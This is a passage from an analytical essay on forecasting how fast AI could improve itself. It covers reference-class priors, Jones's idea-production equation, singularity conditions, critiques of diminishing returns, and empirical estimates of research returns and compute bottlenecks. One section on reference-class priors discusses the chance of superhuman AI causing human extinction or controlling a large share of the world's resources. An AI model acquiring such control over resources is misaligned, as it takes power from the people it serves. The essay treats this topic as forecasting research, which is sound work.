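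Yudkowsky considers the steady improvement of computer chips a pattern of this sort, because it depends on engineers who think at human speed. Engineers who thought a million times faster could do as much thinking in 21 hours as a human could in the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

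Hanson reasonably replies that his reference class consists of breaks with the past. Farming and industry each changed what made economies grow, yet the speed-ups were of similar size. Yudkowsky answers that the human brain stayed much the same throughout. In his view, only the arrival of humans changed the kind of mind that did the inventing, which leaves a single precedent. He also asked which well-tested idea could have predicted human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

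The Lucas critique is a sound reason to distrust an old trend, and here it gives some reason to expect the break to be upwards, but it does not show how far. Yudkowsky said that his reasoning could support a claim like "Things should speed up here", but not a particular doubling time. Hanson's method does produce numbers, but it relies on his series of growth modes continuing roughly as before, and he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not.

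### A careful use of the method

Freitas-Groff used six reference classes instead of choosing one: newly intelligent species, other threats of extinction, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective products. The exercise concerns how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and what share of the world's resources it would control, rather than how fast it would arrive. Freitas-Groff gave more weight to the classes that seemed more relevant, and published the weights so that readers could change them.

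Even within one reference class, the estimate depends on what counts as a case. No invention has yet caused human extinction. Counting each broad category of threatening invention as one case gives a 5% chance of extinction within fifty years of the next one, while counting each invention separately gives 0.6%. With no extinctions on record, the estimate also depends on the choice of formula. The 5% corresponds to nine categories, for which Laplace's rule would give 1/11, or 9%.

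Across all the reference classes, Freitas-Groff found that the prior for extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the prior for AI's share of resources anywhere from 5% to 60%.

Only one reference class, large animals after humans arrived, gives a probability of extinction of 50% or more. Half of those species died out. Widening the class from humans to all great apes lowers the average to about 6%, because Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species. Someone who uses history to support high odds of extinction is therefore relying on humans being the right comparison, and can argue for that directly.

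The large animals are also the closest thing in the collection to evidence about speed. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, between 62% and 80% of large animals died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff offers this as an analogy for a fast takeoff. The comparison may indicate how much worse a sudden arrival is than a gradual one, but it doesn't help predict which to expect from AI.

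Freitas-Groff presents the priors as starting points and encourages readers to adjust them. When the starting points differ more than a thousandfold, the adjustments mostly determine the final answer, and for takeoff they depend on how the feedback loop in AI research works.

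## Modelling how AI research could feed on itself

Most recent models of takeoff adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. If AI replaces the human researchers Jones had in mind, his equation becomes a model of recursive self-improvement. Forecasters can use it to work out whether each round of progress comes faster or slower than the last.

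### Jones's equation for ideas

The equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much work the software does with a given amount of compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the chance that teams try the same idea and for the time large groups spend on coordination. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ were 0.6, they would make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast.

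The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed group of researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, each doubling of A takes the group 2^β times as long as the one before. At β = 0.8, a group that needed one year for its first doubling would need 147 years for its tenth.

Jones argues that technology has kept improving at a steady rate because the number of researchers has kept growing. If L grows at a constant percentage rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is called the returns to research, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.75, so each doubling of cumulative research effort produces three-quarters of a doubling in efficiency.

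### Letting AI supply the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If the company devotes an amount of compute C to running AI researchers, then L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now affects progress in two ways. It adds research labour, which raises the exponent by λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the exponent by β. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes less time than the last. The table shows what happens when λ is 0.6:

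| β | r = λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer | 20 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In the last two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is a finite-time singularity, and in this model it happens whenever r is above 1.

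The table uses the more common definition of r, λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The two values cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. In the bottom row, for example, Ord's r would be 1.3 rather than 2.

An r above 1 does not guarantee a hard takeoff. If r is 1.2 and software efficiency takes a year to double the first time, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take seven and a half years. A forecaster also needs to know how long the first doubling takes and how many doublings separate the first fully automated research from superintelligence.

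The starting speed can matter more than r. Suppose that efficiency was doubling once a year when people did the research, that superintelligence is ten doublings away, and that λ is 0.6. Suppose also that a takeoff is hard if it takes less than twelve months and soft if it takes longer. If automation multiplies research labour a thousandfold, progress is 63 times as fast at the start. The first doubling then takes about six days. Even with r at 0.75, which makes each doubling slower than the last, all ten take about four months, so the takeoff is hard. If automation multiplies labour only fivefold, the first doubling takes about four months. With r at 2, each doubling is faster than the last, but all ten still take about 19 months, so the takeoff is soft.

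Both calculations ignore experiments' need for compute, which could greatly reduce the speed-up from extra labour. They also assume that full automation happens all at once. If people hand over their work gradually, some of those ten doublings may happen before automation is complete.

### Partial automation and wider loops

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition. It follows an improvement around the loop and describes each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the previous one. Progress accelerates without extra chips or people if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response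 of capability to software efficiency.

For example, suppose r is 1.2 but people still do much of the research, so a 10% gain in software efficiency adds only about 5% to total research effort. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.5 gives 0.6, and progress slows unless the company adds people or compute. As AI takes over more of the work, the same r could become enough to keep progress from slowing.

The elasticities can also fall, in which case the acceleration is temporary, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a growth spurt. For example, a training process might have two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI might be able to improve only one of them. Progress on that step may accelerate for a while, but even if the step eventually needs no compute, the whole process will still need half as much as before. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become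 at most twice as fast.

Other loops make takeoff more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. Better software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so a software loop that would die out by itself might still take off as part of the network.

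In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. That could still be a soft takeoff, since several of those years might pass between AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent.

A forecast can also depend on whether it treats organisations separately or as one system. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), organisations that share their improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them is on its own. A forecaster who studied each one separately would then wrongly expect progress to slow down.

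### Whether growth reaches infinity

All these conclusions depend on the form of the equation as well as the numbers in it. Jones's equation makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A, but no experiment has established that AI research follows such a rule over the range that matters. Ord therefore starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule linking the level of AI to its speed of improvement.

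To find out whether A becomes infinite at a definite date, he adds up the time that each small gain takes. Going from A to A + dA takes a time dA/f(A), just as the time to drive a short stretch of road is its length divided by the speed. The total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity, and there is a singularity if and only if this integral is finite.

If f(A) = A^1.1 and A starts at 1, the integral is 10, so A becomes infinite after ten units of time. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite. It still grows faster than any exponential, because each squaring of A takes the same time. Starting from 10, A reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals.

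This kind of growth could arise if A measures the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. It cannot arise in Jones's equation, which allows only growth slower than exponential, exactly exponential growth, or growth to infinity at a definite date. Ord admits that, among equations of the form dA/dt = f(A), the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that slightly stronger diminishing returns could easily push growth out of it. But the argument that the zone is negligible because the exponent would need one exact value depends mostly on the assumption that f(A) is a power of A.

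Measurements over a limited range can't settle which rule is right. When A is about 22,000, a 1% increase in A raises dA/dt by 1.1% under both A^1.1 and A log A. Researchers who measured only that response couldn't distinguish the two rules, although A reaches infinity in a finite time under the first but not the second. Ord accepts that a response above 1% is some evidence for a singularity, but whether one occurs depends on the whole curve, including levels of AI that nobody has built.

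Like Roodman's equation for world output, any equation that sends A to infinity must fail at some point. The odds of takeoff depend on how far AI gets before that happens. If the equation fails after two doublings, AI might not get much beyond human ability, whereas thirty doublings would be a billionfold gain. Jones's equation includes no ceiling, so a forecaster has to add one by judgement.

### The time needed to go round the loop

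A differential equation treats progress as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to build and test a new system before they can use it. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, affects whether growth can reach infinity more than the size of the gain in each round does.

If progress follows the equation dA/dt = A², with time in months and A starting at 1, continuous progress makes A infinite after one month. If the benefits arrive only at the end of each month, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A still grows very fast, but it is finite at every date, because only finitely many months have passed and each has added a finite amount.

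A singularity requires the rounds to become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described such a case in 1985, in which AIs take over the work of making computers faster and run on those computers themselves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AIs think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

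Ord proves that, in general, it is necessary and sufficient that the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Even gains that shrink from 1 to a half, a third, a quarter and so on are large enough, because their sum has no limit. Generation times that shrink in the same way also have an infinite sum, so they are too long, however large the gain per round.

Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Ord estimates that a loop that depends on new chip-making technology takes decades, while one that depends on better training methods takes months. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions, but this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out quickly. If rounds take twelve months, then six, then three and so on, even infinitely many rounds would fit within two years. With a minimum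 of one month, the first ten rounds take 28 and a half months, and each later round adds another month.

Ord expects such a minimum to divide an intelligence explosion into phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress continues at a high but steady percentage rate, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out. This account has no singularity in the mathematical sense, but the takeoff could still be hard. Even at a constant ten times its former speed, AI research would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

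The first nuclear reactor shows how much the delay can matter. Yudkowsky, who uses it to introduce the question of returns, writes that each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fragments. With the same gain per generation but no need to wait for the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew only the gain per generation could not have predicted whether Enrico Fermi's team would have time to shut the reactor down.

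### More researchers or better ones

When A measures efficiency, Jones's equation describes an explosion in the quantity of research labour rather than in intelligence, because each doubling of A allows twice as many copies of the AI to work at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality. The equation then implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

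Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks depend on one another, so a lot of work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another.

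If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest, total research output is at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the same people would produce without AI. When σ is zero, no task can make up for another, so automating 90% of the tasks raises output at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold if half of the tasks are automated and about 370-fold if 90% are.

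Efficiency gains alone are therefore limited by the tasks that people still have to do. Capability gains alone fail because they spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. To sustain a software intelligence explosion, each doubling of research effort has to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by human tasks. Neither return can compensate for the other, so the lower one determines whether growth keeps accelerating. Tadepalli's central estimates put the return on efficiency barely above 1 and the return on capability well above it.

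Tadepalli's model improves on a single r, but it has its own simplifications. It leaves out the compute that experiments use. It treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with fewer resources, so an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as more efficient. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so it is unsuited to studying what happens after AI takes over all of them.

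Even a successful loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI can practise making programs faster and learn from the results because speed is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a business strategy is good. If the narrow abilities improved quickly while a lack of data held back the broad ones, r could be well above 1 without AI ever becoming superintelligent at virtually all cognitive tasks.

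Whether an AI's progress appears to go to infinity also depends on the scale used to measure it. In one of Ord's examples, engineers measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake. If it becomes perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, this measure goes to infinity, while the percentage of tasks it gets right rises only to 100%. The AI might still be unable to do anything outside that set.

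### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Many people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion think returns diminish too quickly for the loop to sustain itself. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) develops this view in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that should have very low odds until its supporters produce extraordinary evidence.

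Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort had to increase eighteen-fold to keep computer chips improving at the steady rate known as Moore's law. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too.

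Jones's equation already includes this effect, as β. Diminishing returns stop the loop from accelerating only if β is greater than λ, and Thorstad's own example of chips suggests that it may not be. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of output, so r was about 5. This number can't be carried over to AI software, because a faster chip needs a factory as well as a design, but it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without r falling below 1. For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that efficiency has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown.

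His second main argument is that bottlenecks limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is the same limit as in Tadepalli's model when σ is zero and AI can do 90% of the tasks. It is a serious obstacle as long as AI can't do the last tenth, though even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic. The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

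Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings. Ord points out that these ratings are logarithmic. Each fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. This weakens the chess example considerably, though it doesn't show which scale matters for AI research.

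The criticism is stronger against two well-known arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement.

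Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* has a similar weakness. He defines the rate of progress as the effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He supposes that AI systems have been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as they get better. If AI then supplies effort in proportion to its own ability, the rate of progress is proportional to the square of that ability, and there is a singularity. In Jones's terms, assuming steady doubling from constant effort means setting β to zero, but the eighteen-fold increase in effort behind Moore's law is good evidence that β is greater than zero for chips.

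Thorstad is surely right that physical limits will eventually end any intelligence explosion. But he argues against growth sustained over several orders of magnitude, so much of his case leaves room for a shorter burst. Whether a burst would be enough for a takeoff depends on how much more capable superintelligence would be than the first AI that can do all AI research, and nobody has measured that gap.

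### The keyhole

A forecaster who doesn't know the law of returns could still predict the outcome if most of the possible laws led to the same one. Yudkowsky tried to show that they do in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He argued that a self-improving AI gets stuck if returns diminish quickly, and improves too fast for people to follow if they don't. Only a finely adjusted law between the two would produce progress over years or decades, the timescale people find natural. He thought AI was unlikely to fall within this narrow range, which he compared to a keyhole.

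Yudkowsky also said that the process was too complicated for anyone to calculate its path. A reader asked why he didn't then admit that he had no idea what would happen. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. He added that human timescales seem normal only because we live on them, just as comfortable temperatures seem normal although most of the universe is far hotter or colder.

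Compounding gives the argument some support. Changing β from 0.3 to 0.8 (with λ at 0.6) makes the takeoff about four times as long over ten doublings, and about eighty times as long over thirty. The further away superintelligence is, the more a small difference in returns matters, and the narrower the range of returns that leads to a soft takeoff.

But an astronomer needs both the size of the keyhole and a probability distribution over the asteroid's possible paths, which comes from measurements of the asteroid's position and the law of gravity. Nobody has such a distribution over the possible laws of returns to AI research, so a narrow range could still be the one most likely to contain the true law.

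Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that λ is 0.6, the first doubling takes a month, and superintelligence is ten doublings away. Suppose also that a forecaster knows only that r lies between 0.3 and 4, which is the same as knowing that β lies between 0.15 and 2. A takeoff counts as hard if it takes less than a year, and as soft if it takes between one and thirty years.

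| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Hard | Soft | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of β in the range | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Every value of r in the range | 83% | 13% | 3% |

Both rows use the same equation and the same range. The chance of a hard takeoff triples because equal steps in β are not equal steps in r, and if we don't know either value, we have no reason to spread probability evenly over one rather than the other.

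Which values of r give a hard takeoff also depends on the starting speed. If the first doubling takes more than a year, none do, because that doubling alone takes longer than the twelve months allowed. AI starts with methods, training runs and chips that come from months and years of human research, which is a reason to expect at least the early rounds of improvement to happen on a human timescale. How long the rounds stay that slow depends on how much AI can shorten them.

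In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that researchers write down explicit curves for the returns and check them against history. Fermi could calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood the difficulty of improving an AI nearly as well. He hoped researchers could at least answer the rougher question of whether the loop would sustain itself.

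## Estimating the model's parameters from data

Whether a software loop speeds up or dies out depends mainly on r, the returns to research, and on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. The elasticity determines how much a company gains from adding AI researchers without adding chips. Economists have tried to estimate both parameters from historical records.

### Choosing what to measure

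The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. If effort doubles while efficiency triples, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. The method is exact when both have long grown at steady rates. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends it only for rough estimates and describes statistical methods that fit Jones's equation to the whole history instead. Those methods need more data, and with only about four observations, researchers have to add prior assumptions about the answer.

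The value of r depends on the unit of output. If researchers replaced A by its square, its growth rate and r would both double, although the technology would be the same. An r of 1 divides acceleration from slowdown only if doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. This threshold doesn't apply to the r of about 5 for computer chips, because that figure comes from counting transistors.

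*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the eighteen-fold rise in research effort behind that figure. Progress per researcher in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study. Bloom and colleagues found that progress per researcher also fell across the other industries, products and firms they examined, and they explain that growth continued only because research effort rose enough to make up for the decline. This suggests that β is above zero in many industries besides computer chips, but a positive β doesn't by itself put r below 1.

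Research effort is often harder to measure than output. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light, but they didn't know how to add up the work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem for chess programs. The input could be the few people who work on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the small group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower r.

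Chess is still one of the better cases, because the program Stockfish is open-source and anyone can test its old versions. Between 2013 and 2024 its developers steadily reduced the computation it needed to play at a given level, with a sudden drop in 2020 when they added neural networks. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. But even for chess, Erdil and colleagues show that two similar ways of modelling the random fluctuations lead to substantially different values of r.

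### Estimates for AI software

For AI itself, researchers have produced several estimates since 2025. Eth and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion, compared how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a more detailed model on that work. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli lists these figures beside a new one from October 2026:

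| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

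Most of the ranges include 1, so they allow both a loop that accelerates and one that slows down. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought studies draw heavily on figures that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

Tadepalli's estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of data. It uses a weighted average of four measures of how fast AI software becomes more efficient, with half the weight on the first and a sixth on each of the others. This average is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Together, these rates give an r of 1.07.

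Tadepalli also mentions other ways to measure research effort. One adds the compute used for experiments to the count of staff. Another counts research and engineering staff across the whole sector, who have increased by only about 23% a year. Combining each measure of efficiency with each measure of effort gives twelve values of r:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Staff at leading companies | Staff and experiment compute | Staff across the sector |
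|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model to a fixed score on science questions: 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level: 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level: 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Only the training gains that don't depend on scale: 1.09-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The highest value is about 70 times the lowest, but some combinations are more sensible than others. Counting the whole sector makes sense if researchers learn from each other's publications, but less so if the best methods are trade secrets. The periods don't match either, because three of the efficiency measures start in 2012 and the staff figures for the leading companies start a decade later. But the first two columns differ only in whether they count experiments as research effort, and that is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

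### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

All of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would multiply while the stock of chips stayed fixed, so the effect on total effort depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. Researchers with few chips might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, or they might accumulate good ideas that they lack the compute to test.

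Economists often describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is total research effort, K is compute, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ here measures substitution between labour and compute, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured substitution between research tasks. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the two inputs are substitutes; if σ is below 1, ρ is negative and they are complements, each of little use without the other.

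Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight, and AI then multiplies labour by a hundred. If σ is 2, the formula averages the inputs' square roots, 1 and 10, to get 5.5, then squares that, so research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, the formula averages the inputs' reciprocals, 1 and 0.01, then inverts the result, so research effort doesn't quite double.

| σ | ρ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
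|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

If labour and chips are substitutes, each round of better software adds useful labour, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1. If they are complements, a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on effective research effort while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must eventually slow down however large r is. The sign of ρ therefore determines whether the loop can keep accelerating without more chips. If σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates only if r is above 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when labour and chips have equal weights.

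A loop that fizzles in this sense could still speed up progress dramatically. The middle row uses a value that Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, at which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Ten years of progress would then take four months, compared with five years under a twofold ceiling. The odds of a hard takeoff therefore depend on how far σ is below 1, as well as on whether it is.

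The ceiling can also be avoided if software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so total effort doubles whatever σ is, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1. This requires that researchers can learn what they need from experiments that need less compute as software improves. If they have to test ideas at the full size of the latest models, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests.

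### Four companies and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by using much more compute per employee. If compute per employee rises by more than 1% when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, then compute and labour are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found a rise of 2.58%, so their estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort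 about 35-fold in the example above with equal weights.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra experiments adds nothing.

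The same 27 observations therefore support an explosion under one description of research and a fizzle under the other. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two descriptions. The first uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

They also checked whether the results survived changes to the data:

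| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which would mean that raw compute and labour are complements. Its standard error is 0.10, so a value slightly above 1 is also compatible with the data. The evidence that compute and labour are substitutes is weaker than it appears from the headline estimate of 2.58.

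The weakest data are on research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The ratio of research to training compute is thus one to three in the press report and nine to one in the estimate, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

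An assumed ratio that was wrong by the same factor throughout the decade would not bias the estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio could. Assuming a fixed ratio weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of training runs, which is poor evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

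### Why more of the same data may not help

Data from more companies and more years would make these estimates more precise, but the main inputs to AI research have been rising together. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and the compute used in training four- to fivefold. When staff and chips both increase every year, it is hard to tell which of them caused the algorithms to improve. Erdil and colleagues report that, in practice, the available measures of research effort may all fail to explain a technology's history significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.

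Several important figures are also private. Staff counts usually mix researchers with sales and operations staff. Companies' spending on running AI models for their own research is the input that would grow explosively in a takeoff, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

Another difficulty is that some improvements help mainly when training runs are large. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and, as Tadepalli reports, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If training compute stopped growing, as the software-only scenario assumes, efficiency might improve much more slowly than it has. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers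 may have found such methods because they were looking for them. Companies were buying more chips every year and had little reason to study what they could do without more. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers (or AIs) would look for different methods.

The estimates of r also come from a period when people did nearly all of the research. Applying them to a takeoff assumes that AI labour would use up the remaining ideas at the same rate as human labour. One test gives some reason to doubt this. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in the shortest time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was one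 run on one task, so the result may reflect a weakness of those agents rather than a general feature of AI research.

### The case for using the estimates anyway

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate depends on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want to replace these with experiments. Erdil and colleagues find neither of the usual ways of measuring AI's software efficiency completely satisfactory, but still think both are better than having no information.

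The estimates narrow the possibilities. The central values of r in the published studies run from 0.83 to 1.89. If λ is 0.6 and compute is not a bottleneck, each doubling of efficiency would take 9% longer than the one before at the lowest r and 18% less time at the highest. Ten doublings would then take about fifteen times as long as the first doubling at the lowest r and about five times as long at the highest. If the first doubling took a week, all ten would take less than four months in both cases, and if it took six months, they would take more than two years. Over ten doublings, the starting speed again matters more than r. This argument is weaker for longer takeoffs, or if we use the full ranges of the estimates instead of their central values.

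A similar argument applies to σ. Compute per researcher has changed enormously over the history of AI, and if labour and raw compute were strong complements, the scarcer of the two should have nearly halted progress at some point. It hasn't, which is a good reason to doubt very low values of σ for raw compute. The argument is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the true input, because the number per researcher may have changed much less.

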